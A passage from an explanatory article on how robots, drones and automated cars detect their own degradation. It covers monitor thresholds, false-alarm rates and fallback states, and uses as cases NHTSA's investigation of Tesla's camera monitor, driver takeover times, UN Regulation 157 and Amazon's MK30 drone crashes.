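# How robots detect their own degradation, and when they should stop or hand over control

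## Faults, monitors and safe states

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles can lose some of their abilities while working, and the signals their software checks do not always show the loss. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway when part of its suspension breaks. The cameras, radar and computer still work, so unless a program compares how the car handles with how it should handle, the software will keep driving at full speed. A person in the driver's seat may feel the change at once. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the car industry as J3016, uses a broken suspension part as an example. The automation may not monitor such a fault, which helps explain why a "Level 3" car, one that drives itself but relies on a person as backup, has to give up control whenever that person asks.

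Degradation is a loss of a machine's ability to do its task safely, whether from a fault, wear, low energy or unfamiliar conditions. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Its designers have to decide what to measure and whether the machine should carry on, slow down, stop or pass control to a person after an alarm.

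### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because a fault can exist without causing an error, and an error can exist without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault that has not yet caused an error is called dormant.

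A cracked cable on one of a delivery robot's wheel-speed sensors shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. The crack is a dormant fault until vibration opens it and the reading drops to zero. The software then holds a false value for that wheel's speed, which is an error. If the software compares all four wheels and discards the odd reading, no failure occurs. If it uses the false reading and speeds up to compensate, the robot runs too fast, which is a failure.

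Most monitors look for errors, because a dormant fault produces nothing to measure and an alarm triggered by a failure comes too late to prevent it. A failure can also be partial. Avižienis and colleagues describe a system as being in "degraded mode" when it still offers some of its services, perhaps slowly.

A robot's performance can degrade without a fault. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise when everything works as built. The second group includes fog, shadows and pedestrians the software overlooks. A monitor that checks only for broken parts will not detect that a car can't see through fog.

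### Four sources of degradation and their traces

Sensor faults are often the easiest to detect. A dead sensor sends nothing, a frozen one repeats the same value without the usual noise, and a biased one sends plausible values that disagree with other sensors or with the laws of motion. The consequences depend on which sensor fails. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a simulation study from Keio University, examines them for a car with one lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and four cameras. Without its front and side cameras, the car cannot detect lane markings, which it needs both to stay in its lane and to leave it. The study does not count a camera failure as hazardous if it only makes it harder to tell a truck from a car, since lidar and radar still supply distance and speed. The analysis assumes that a failed sensor returns no data, which is the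 easiest failure to detect. It does not cover faults such as a muddy lens, where the camera keeps sending images.

Wear is slow, so one day's data look much like the next's. It becomes visible in comparisons of the same movement over weeks or months, as the motor draws more current and the joint vibrates more or develops more play. Heavier loads and cold lubricant also change these signals, so a trend in motor current may have a cause other than gear wear.

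Low energy is the one source of degradation that machines routinely measure directly, through a falling charge estimate and a voltage that sags under load. The difficulty is forecasting whether the charge will last. A battery's remaining energy depends on its age and temperature, and the energy a drone needs to get home depends on the wind, so a 20% charge may be ample one day and too little another.

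A learned robot system can fail even when all its parts work, because the conditions it meets may differ from those in its training data. This difference is called distribution shift. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how the best current policies, the programs that turn a robot's observations into actions, remain sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the wording of instructions. Failures can then arise abruptly, without clear warning. Any sign of them is in the neural network's inputs, which look unlike the training data, or in its outputs, as when one planned movement contradicts the plan of a moment before. Unfamiliar inputs are an unreliable sign of failure, because a policy may cope perfectly well with a scene it has never met.

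### Score, threshold and response

Every monitor has a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a number that a program computes from the machine's data, such as a residual, which is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value a model of the machine predicts. The threshold is the value at which the score triggers an alarm, and the response is what the machine does next.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor for a walking humanoid. A neural network scores how close the robot is to a state from which it cannot recover its balance. If the score exceeds −0.2 or the network's uncertainty exceeds 0.2, the robot switches from its walking policy to a balancing policy. The choice of score matters a great deal. A monitor trained with an earlier method triggered on more than 86% of harmless states, which would have interrupted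 the robot constantly.

A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing relevant is wrong (a false alarm), raise no alarm for a degradation (a missed detection), or raise the alarm too late. The detection delay is the time from the start of a degradation to the alarm.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults, and catches them sooner, but causes more false alarms. In an invented example, a healthy machine's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault moves the centre to 2.5. With the threshold at 3, only 0.13% of healthy readings cause a false alarm, but 69% of readings during the fault stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the misses to 31% but raises false alarms to 2.3% of healthy readings, about seventeen times as many. If wear instead raises the centre gradually, by 0.1 a day, the centre reaches 2 after twenty days and 3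 after thirty. Designers can also require several high readings in a row before the alarm sounds, which reduces false alarms but delays detection. Reducing false alarms, misses and delay together requires a score that better separates healthy readings from faulty ones.

How much delay is acceptable before an alarm depends on what must happen after it. Under the hardest pushes, the humanoid's monitor predicted failure with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That is enough time for an automatic response to start, but not for a person to take over. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks a person to take over. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to gain time by using one network to estimate the risk in the current camera image and another to predict the risk that would follow from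 the robot's next action.

Published detection rates also depend on what the researchers count. Agia scores each attempt at a task as a whole. A warning at any point in a failed attempt counts as a correct detection, and a successful attempt with no warnings counts as a true negative. This rule is reasonable when nobody can tell exactly when an attempt began to go wrong, but it also counts warnings as correct if they came before there was anything to detect.

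### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Consider a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation. The monitor catches 95% of such faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours. Both figures sound good. Over 10,000 hours the monitor will on average produce 0.95 real alarms and, from the 9,999 fault-free hours, about 100 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

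0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or fewer than one in a hundred.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. If it caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of fault-free hours, would raise the share to nearly 9%. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could give only one false alarm in about 10,500 hours. At the original rate, a machine in continuous service gives a false alarm about every four days. A technician who has checked fifty of them and found nothing will probably be slow to check the next. If the response is an automatic stop on a motorway, the false alarms may well cause more harm than the fault would have. Whether a given rate is tolerable depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a missed fault. This comparison is the basis for a stopping rule given later.

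Even allowing a false alarm in 1% of hours sets a strict limit, because monitors compute their scores many times a minute. *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor for robots that carry out multi-step tasks, takes about 180 to 200 milliseconds for each stretch of data, so it could make some 18,000 checks an hour. If the checks were independent, the limit would allow about one false alarm in 1.8 million checks. Successive checks use almost the same data, so the actual limit is looser, but how much looser has to be measured.

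Laboratory tests seldom reveal this problem because failures are common in them. In 40 real-world trials in which a robot packed reels, *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failure events and never triggered a recovery by mistake. That is a good result for a robot that fails so often, but 40 trials without a false trigger are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-trigger rate of up to about 7% per trial. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones on a robot that rarely failed.

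### Calibration

Many learned systems report a confidence with each decision. It makes sense to use that confidence as the score only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system actually succeeds. When a calibrated robot gives tasks 80% confidence, about 80% of them succeed. The table compares two imaginary robots, each with 100 tasks at every level of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Successes, robot A | Successes, robot B |
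|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| 80% | 79 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Robot A is well calibrated, but robot B is overconfident by 17 percentage points on average, and by the most when it reports the highest confidence. If both robots had to ask a person whenever their confidence was below 90%, robot A would fail one in twenty of the tasks it did alone, and robot B would fail one in four.

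A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. A robot that reported 78% confidence on every task, and succeeded at 78% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help identify the tasks it was about to fail. Calibration can also be lost when conditions change, such as when a robot moves from a bright warehouse to a dim one. Conformal prediction, which uses past data to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, has the same limit, because the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones.

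### Stopping safely and carrying on

What a machine can do after an alarm depends largely on how it was designed. A fail-safe machine stops working and enters a state where it does no harm, as an industrial arm does when it cuts its motors and applies its brakes. A fail-operational machine keeps working at full performance despite the fault, usually because it has backup parts that can do the same job. A fail-degraded machine keeps working at reduced performance, as a car with an engine fault does when it continues at low speed in "limp home" mode.

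These definitions follow Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), who found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that engineers had been using the terms in conflicting ways. Some had called a system fail-operational if it kept only enough function to come to a stop. The taxonomy classifies a system by whether, under each combination of faults, it can stay in a safe state, still performs its function, and performs it as well as a healthy system should.

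One example is a car that steers by two electric motors, with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. When motor A develops a fault, it applies no torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational for that fault. If motor B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. Motor A is fail-safe in both cases. Each label applies to a particular combination of faults, so the same steering system may have no safe response when both motors fail together.

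Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. In practice, it is a condition that the machine can reach and hold. An arm that stands still with its brakes on is usually in a safe state, but a drone with its motors off is safe only on the ground.

A machine's fallback is the behaviour it switches to when normal operation should not continue, and it needs working parts of its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, gives the example of a robot that has to interrupt a task while carrying a mug. Setting the mug down is a good fallback if a suitable surface is near and the way to it is clear. If the robot judges both with the faulty camera that caused the interruption, the fallback is no safer than continuing the task. For cars, SAE International assigns the fallback by level of automation. At Level 3, a person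 is responsible for it. At Level 4, where the car drives itself only in specified conditions, and at Level 5, where it drives itself everywhere, the automated system must be able to perform the fallback alone.

### The minimal risk condition

A fallback in driving usually ends in a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or an automated system may bring a vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, the definition does not require the lowest possible risk. Stopping on the hard shoulder qualifies, and stopping in a live traffic lane may too. The European Commission likewise requires only a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, because the remaining risk may be unacceptably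 high.

A post by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition is circular. If the term means whatever stop a system can manage in the circumstances, a car that can only ever stop in its lane always achieves one, and its maker could call it Level 4. The post proposes distinguishing the attainable condition from the expected one. A car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic cannot reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. A car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer may also have to stop in its lane. But if its wheels and engine still work and the shoulder is free, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the automated system has failed to reach it. The distinction requires a clear line between the automated system and the rest of the car, which the post acknowledges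 is hard to draw because a brake actuator, for example, might belong to either.

A draft amendment to the United Nations rules on automated driving replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a more modest term, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The amendment is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives a range of possible end states, from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Under the new term, the machine and its designers still choose among them.

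### From aircraft models to neural networks

By 1967, computer engineers had combined error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the idea of a fault-tolerant system. In the early 1970s control engineers, among them Richard Beard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to detect faults by comparing a machine's sensor readings with the predictions of a mathematical model run alongside it. A mismatch meant that something had failed, and the pattern of mismatches could indicate which part. This method saved the weight and cost of installing three of every sensor, and it spread through aviation and the process industries in the following decades. It depends on equations that describe how the healthy machine behaves. A neural network that turns camera images into movements has no such equations for its correct output, so from the mid-2010s researchers used scores instead, first the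 network's own confidence and then measures of how unfamiliar its input was. More recent monitors for robots, including Agia's, also check whether successive planned movements are consistent and whether the task is progressing.

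## Tesla's camera monitor and the time a driver needs

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes. It is Level 2 in SAE International's scheme, so the driver has to watch the road all the time and step in whenever the car gets something wrong. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and it includes a runtime monitor that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer show the road properly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calls this monitor the "degradation detection system" and is investigating whether it detects glare, fog and dust early enough for the driver to act.

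### The investigation

In May 2021 Tesla began to leave out the forward-facing radar that its cars had used alongside cameras, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla engineers had reportedly warned the chief executive, Elon Musk, that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them. Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of the same change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

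The crash that led to the investigation happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, on Interstate 17 in Arizona. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane, according to a police statement reported by KQED. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic when a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed and killed her. Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight obscures the road. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* also attributes the earlier collision to blinding sun, so human drivers had just crashed in the same conditions. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

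Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. That October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that initially covered four crashes. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's first set of questions to Tesla, was mainly about how well FSD drives in poor visibility. By 2026 the agency was concentrating on whether FSD can detect that its cameras are impaired and alert the driver in time.

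NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In each of the crashes that NHTSA found only by reviewing Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

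According to Tesla's analysis, the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. There may have been more, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Crash records also leave out most of the monitor's successes, because a driver who gets a timely alert usually doesn't crash. MarketBeat reports that Tesla's customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD by April 2026, but that total covers all kinds of weather. Judging the monitor would require knowing the share of glare, fog and dust episodes in which it raised an alert, and how early it did so.

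NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day in March, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA believes is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek has not seen the document but thinks it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That may be right, but the title alone is weak evidence. Another request concerns the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime.

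On 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla still had to explain the monitor's timing by 12 August. The case was open then and had not led to a recall. Tesla has recalled FSD twice before, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), because the software rolled through stop signs and broke other traffic laws. Both times the remedy was a software update. An update could also change the monitor's threshold or bring back the chime, but it could not add radar to cars that lack it.

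### How a camera can estimate its own visibility

The simplest checks use the image itself. A program can look for glare by counting the pixels at their maximum value, and for blur by measuring how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so a patch that hardly changes over several seconds of driving is probably blocked. These checks take little computation, but harmless scenes can trigger them. A snow-covered field can be mistaken for blur because it has few sharp edges, and the night sky above an empty road can be mistaken for a blocked patch because it hardly changes.

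Fog lends itself to more exact measurement because it reduces contrast with distance in a known way. An object with contrast C₀ at close range has, at a distance d, a contrast of

C = C₀ e^(−βd),

where β measures how much light the fog scatters or absorbs per metre. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. Hautière, Tarel and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Fog Detection and Estimation of Visibility Distance through Use of an Onboard Camera*, estimated β from a single image. Towards the horizon, the road surface fades into the brightness of the fog. On a flat road, the brightness changes fastest at the row of the image that shows the road at a distance of 2/β. If that row corresponds to 67 metres, β is 0.03 per metre and visibility is 100 metres. A car 50 metres away then keeps 22% of its contrast, and one at 150 metres keeps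 about 1%. The method fails if a lorry hides the road or the road isn't flat.

NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla uses a learned classifier, a neural network trained on images labelled as clear or degraded. The agency asked how large the training sets are for two programs called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", how many of their images show fog, glare or dust, what the decision thresholds are, and how many true and false alarms the programs produced.

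A classifier can learn that snow is harmless, but only if its training images are labelled accurately. Someone who labels images by eye judges whether a person could make out the road, but the label should record whether the driving software can. One solution is to label images in hindsight. If the software normally detects parked lorries at 150 metres and detects one only at 40 metres, the images from the preceding seconds were degraded, even if they looked clear to a person. This doesn't work for objects the software never detected, unless another record, such as a crash report, shows they were there.

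NHTSA also asks how Tesla has tried since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Tesla has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to avoid false alarms, because drivers may start to ignore them.

A second type of sensor provides a check that doesn't depend on the camera image. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog hardly affects it and glare doesn't affect it. If the radar indicates a large object 80 metres ahead and the cameras indicate an empty lane, a program can raise an alarm without knowing which sensor is wrong. More cameras are a poor substitute, because backups help only to the extent that they fail independently, and glare from the sun can affect all the forward cameras at once.

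Musk objects to radar because he thinks such disagreements make driving worse. In messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar "reduces signal/noise". Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Musk's point about ordinary radar has some merit, since older units can mistake bridges and overhead signs for obstacles, and braking hard for a bridge is dangerous. But a radar too noisy to control the brakes might still be good enough for a monitor, which could respond to a disagreement with an alert or a gentle slowdown. Bridges would still cause false alarms, and only road tests could show whether drivers would tolerate them.

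A car without radar still has a few other checks. It can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate when the sun will be low and straight ahead. It can also treat the sudden disappearance of a vehicle it was tracking as a sign that the cameras are failing. Neither check would help if a dust cloud hid a vehicle the car had never detected.

### Tesla's answer

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company described this on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. Musk said on the call that a camera's picture looks washed out in direct sun largely because of the image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw readings into a viewable picture. Tesla bypasses this processor and feeds the raw readings to its neural network. The name is imprecise, because ordinary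 camera sensors measure accumulated electric charge and do not count individual photons.

An image processor compresses the range of brightness and can turn a dark car and a slightly lighter road into the same shade, whereas raw readings keep them distinct. But raw readings still include the noise that stray light adds. The noise in a pixel is roughly the square root of the number of electrons it collects. If a pixel showing the car collects 1,000 electrons and one showing the road collects 1,200, the difference of 200 is about six times the noise of about 33. If sunlight scattered by the windscreen adds 9,000 electrons to each pixel, the difference is still 200 but the noise rises to about 100. Averaging over many pixels can still reveal a nearby car, but a distant one covers only a few. Where pixels have reached their maximum value, the difference cannot be recovered.

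Fog and dust also reduce contrast before light reaches the camera, so photon-counting helps much less with them than with glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, a list of the cars that have the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Musk gave another answer on a call in April 2026. MarketBeat quotes him as saying that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and reports that the NHTSA filings refer to older vehicles. Transport Topics reports instead that Tesla changed the cameras on older vehicles. If Tesla changed the cameras only in new cars, that would not help the cars already on the road. EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* supports MarketBeat's account, because in it Musk says that cars with Hardware 3, an older Tesla computer, would need new cameras as well as a new computer before they could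 drive unsupervised.

Musk also argues that relying on cameras saves money. In Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, he estimates that a Tesla costs 20 to 25% as much as a car from the robotaxi company Waymo, which uses what he calls an "expensive sensor suite". This price difference is a reason not to fit everything Waymo fits, but a much weaker reason to leave out a single forward radar, which Tesla used to include in its own mass-produced cars.

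Tesla's manuals require the driver to stay attentive at all times, but an attentive driver who sees glare without an alert may not know that it is stopping the cameras from working properly. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know this, or did not realise that avoiding a hazard was up to them. The agency lists statements that might mislead them, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has also objected to a Tesla feature that may encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. None of this shows what the nine drivers believed, but it is a reason not to rely on their attention.

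### The time between glare and a standstill

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to divide the monitor's response into intervals. The first runs from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it. The next three are the time the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, the time it takes to alert the driver, and the time between the alert and disengagement. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it gives up control. The driver's response and the braking come after these intervals.

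In this example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a stopped vehicle that its cameras cannot detect because of glare. The times in the table are assumptions and do not come from Tesla.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of glare to recognition | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert to the driver's braking | 2.5 s | 75 m |
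| Braking at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 10.0 s | 225 m |

If the glare begins when the car is less than 225 metres from the stopped vehicle, a driver who waits for the alert will hit the vehicle. The car covers two-thirds of the 225 metres before the driver brakes.

An alert immediately before a crash is almost useless. If it comes two seconds before impact, the stopped vehicle is 60 metres away, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to start braking hits it at full speed. A very quick driver who brakes after one second has 30 metres left and still hits it at 23 metres per second, or about 84 km/h.

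The car can shorten the distance it travels by slowing down as soon as it recognises the problem. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², until the driver takes over, the total distance falls from 225 to 189 metres, or from 330 to 237 metres if the driver needs six seconds to respond. Slowing down also helps when the same sun dazzles the driver, who may not benefit much from an alert. However, every false alarm then slows the car, which annoys its occupants and may surprise the driver behind.

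### How long drivers take to resume control

The 2.5 seconds assumed for the driver is close to the average in experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so repeated trials tend to make drivers look faster than they would be on a first takeover.

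Drivers also responded sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. This makes Tesla's removal of the chime a concern, since a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss a yellow message altogether.

Drivers' takeover times vary much more than the averages suggest. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at about 70 mph when there was no emergency. With nothing else to do, they took a median of 4.6 seconds, but times ranged from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds. When they were reading, the median was 6.1 seconds and the range was 3.2 to 21.0 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel more than 770 metres during the slowest response.

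Some of these drivers may have been slow because the situation wasn't urgent, and most would probably have reacted faster to an obstacle. But an alert about degraded cameras may not seem urgent either if the road looks empty, so response times from calm situations may be a better estimate of how long drivers would take to respond to it.

Drivers can take over quickly but poorly. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues alerted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after a takeover.

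Many of these experiments let people look away from the road, which FSD drivers are not supposed to do, but drivers who are watching the road can also fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 76 drivers in cars that drove themselves very reliably for about half an hour. Then a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag appeared in the car's path, and the driver had to intervene to avoid it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Many of those who crashed probably did so because they expected the car to deal with the object. People may be more trusting on a test track than on a real road, but the result counts against the assumption that a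 watching driver needs little warning.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads and let the driver look away. The first version, which took effect in 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The United States does not apply the regulation, and it does not cover FSD, which is Level 2.

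When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. Within four seconds, the car must make the demand more insistent and add a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the transition demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point.

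Ten seconds would have been enough for a typical driver who was reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest. The manoeuvre is for drivers who do not respond in time. The car must also confirm that a driver is available by checking for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and issue a transition demand if the driver seems to be absent or asleep.

At 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres during a ten-second wait and another 113 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It has to rely on its sensors to drive safely for all 413 metres, even though it has already detected a problem. It can do this if rain is gradually reducing the sensors' range, and the regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for such conditions, such as slowing down. But if sudden glare or dust has blinded the car's only type of sensor, it cannot drive that distance safely.

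The regulation makes an exception for severe failures of the automated system or the vehicle, after which the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin immediately, with harder braking if necessary. This avoids ten more seconds of driving with failed equipment, but the driver may get little or no warning before the car starts to stop. The exception helps only if the car detects the failure. A monitor that misclassifies a glare-filled image as an empty road will not trigger the transition demand or the manoeuvre.

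Level 2 drivers, who have to watch the road, may get no warning at all, while drivers who are allowed to read get ten seconds and an automatic stop. More than a quarter of the supervising drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment did not respond at once, contrary to the usual justification for this difference.

In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft of a broader global regulation on automated driving systems, including those that need no driver. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. If nobody is at the wheel, that argument cannot rely on handing control to a driver, though a remote helper may be able to advise the car.

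## Drones that switched off their motors in the air

A multirotor drone's software has to stop the propellers once the drone has landed. A program called a landing detector uses sensor readings to detect when that has happened. If it falsely detects a landing while the drone is in the air, the drone falls. Amazon lost two delivery drones this way on one morning in December 2024, and a prototype passenger aircraft crashed for much the same reason in 2019.

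### The Amazon crashes

Amazon's MK30 drone takes off and lands vertically on six propellers, and it drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for the drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., one MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. It was 217 feet (66 metres) up when its software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 lost power at 183 feet (56 metres). These details come from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account. Nobody was hurt.

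The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s probable cause statement attributes the loss of engine power to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's copy of the record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes a fuller NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

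The false height came from lidar, according to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed. A lidar measures height by timing a laser pulse's return from the ground, which takes about 0.44 microseconds from 66 metres. DroneDJ reports that the update had made the sensors more sensitive, which would explain the error. A more sensitive lidar can detect weaker echoes, such as one from a raindrop just below the sensor. That echo returns much sooner than one from the ground, so the software could treat the drop as ground a few centimetres away.

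It is unclear whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that both drones flew through light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. A light shower could have missed the nearest weather station, though that is a guess. Both accounts link the crashes to the new software.

Amazon paused customer deliveries on 17 January 2025. It told GeekWire that the crashes were not the primary reason and that its tests are meant to push drones past their limits. It later gave dust as a reason, since dust could also disturb the altitude sensor. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Amazon wrote that "we hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights". Given the Pendleton crashes, that can be true only if it refers to dust alone or leaves out test flights. The US Federal Aviation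 Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March, and Amazon then resumed deliveries.

### The missing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. It has not explained why, but engineers often remove parts to save weight and cost, and the MK30 no longer has to land in customers' gardens.

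Three people familiar with the crashes said the switches might have prevented them. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches and now used "multiple sensor inputs", so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. She declined to describe how the altitude-sensing systems work.

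If the account of the MK27 is right, the critics have the stronger argument in this case, because two open switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading. Kudrna's objection is stronger in general, because switches can jam and a badly designed rule can make them useless.

The later MK30 accidents that FLYING describes were collisions, including two with the same crane in October 2025. The most recent accident was also a collision. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage during take-off in Michigan on 20 November 2026. This is mildly encouraging about the repair, but it would be stronger evidence if Amazon published how many flights the drones had made.

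### Aurora's prototype

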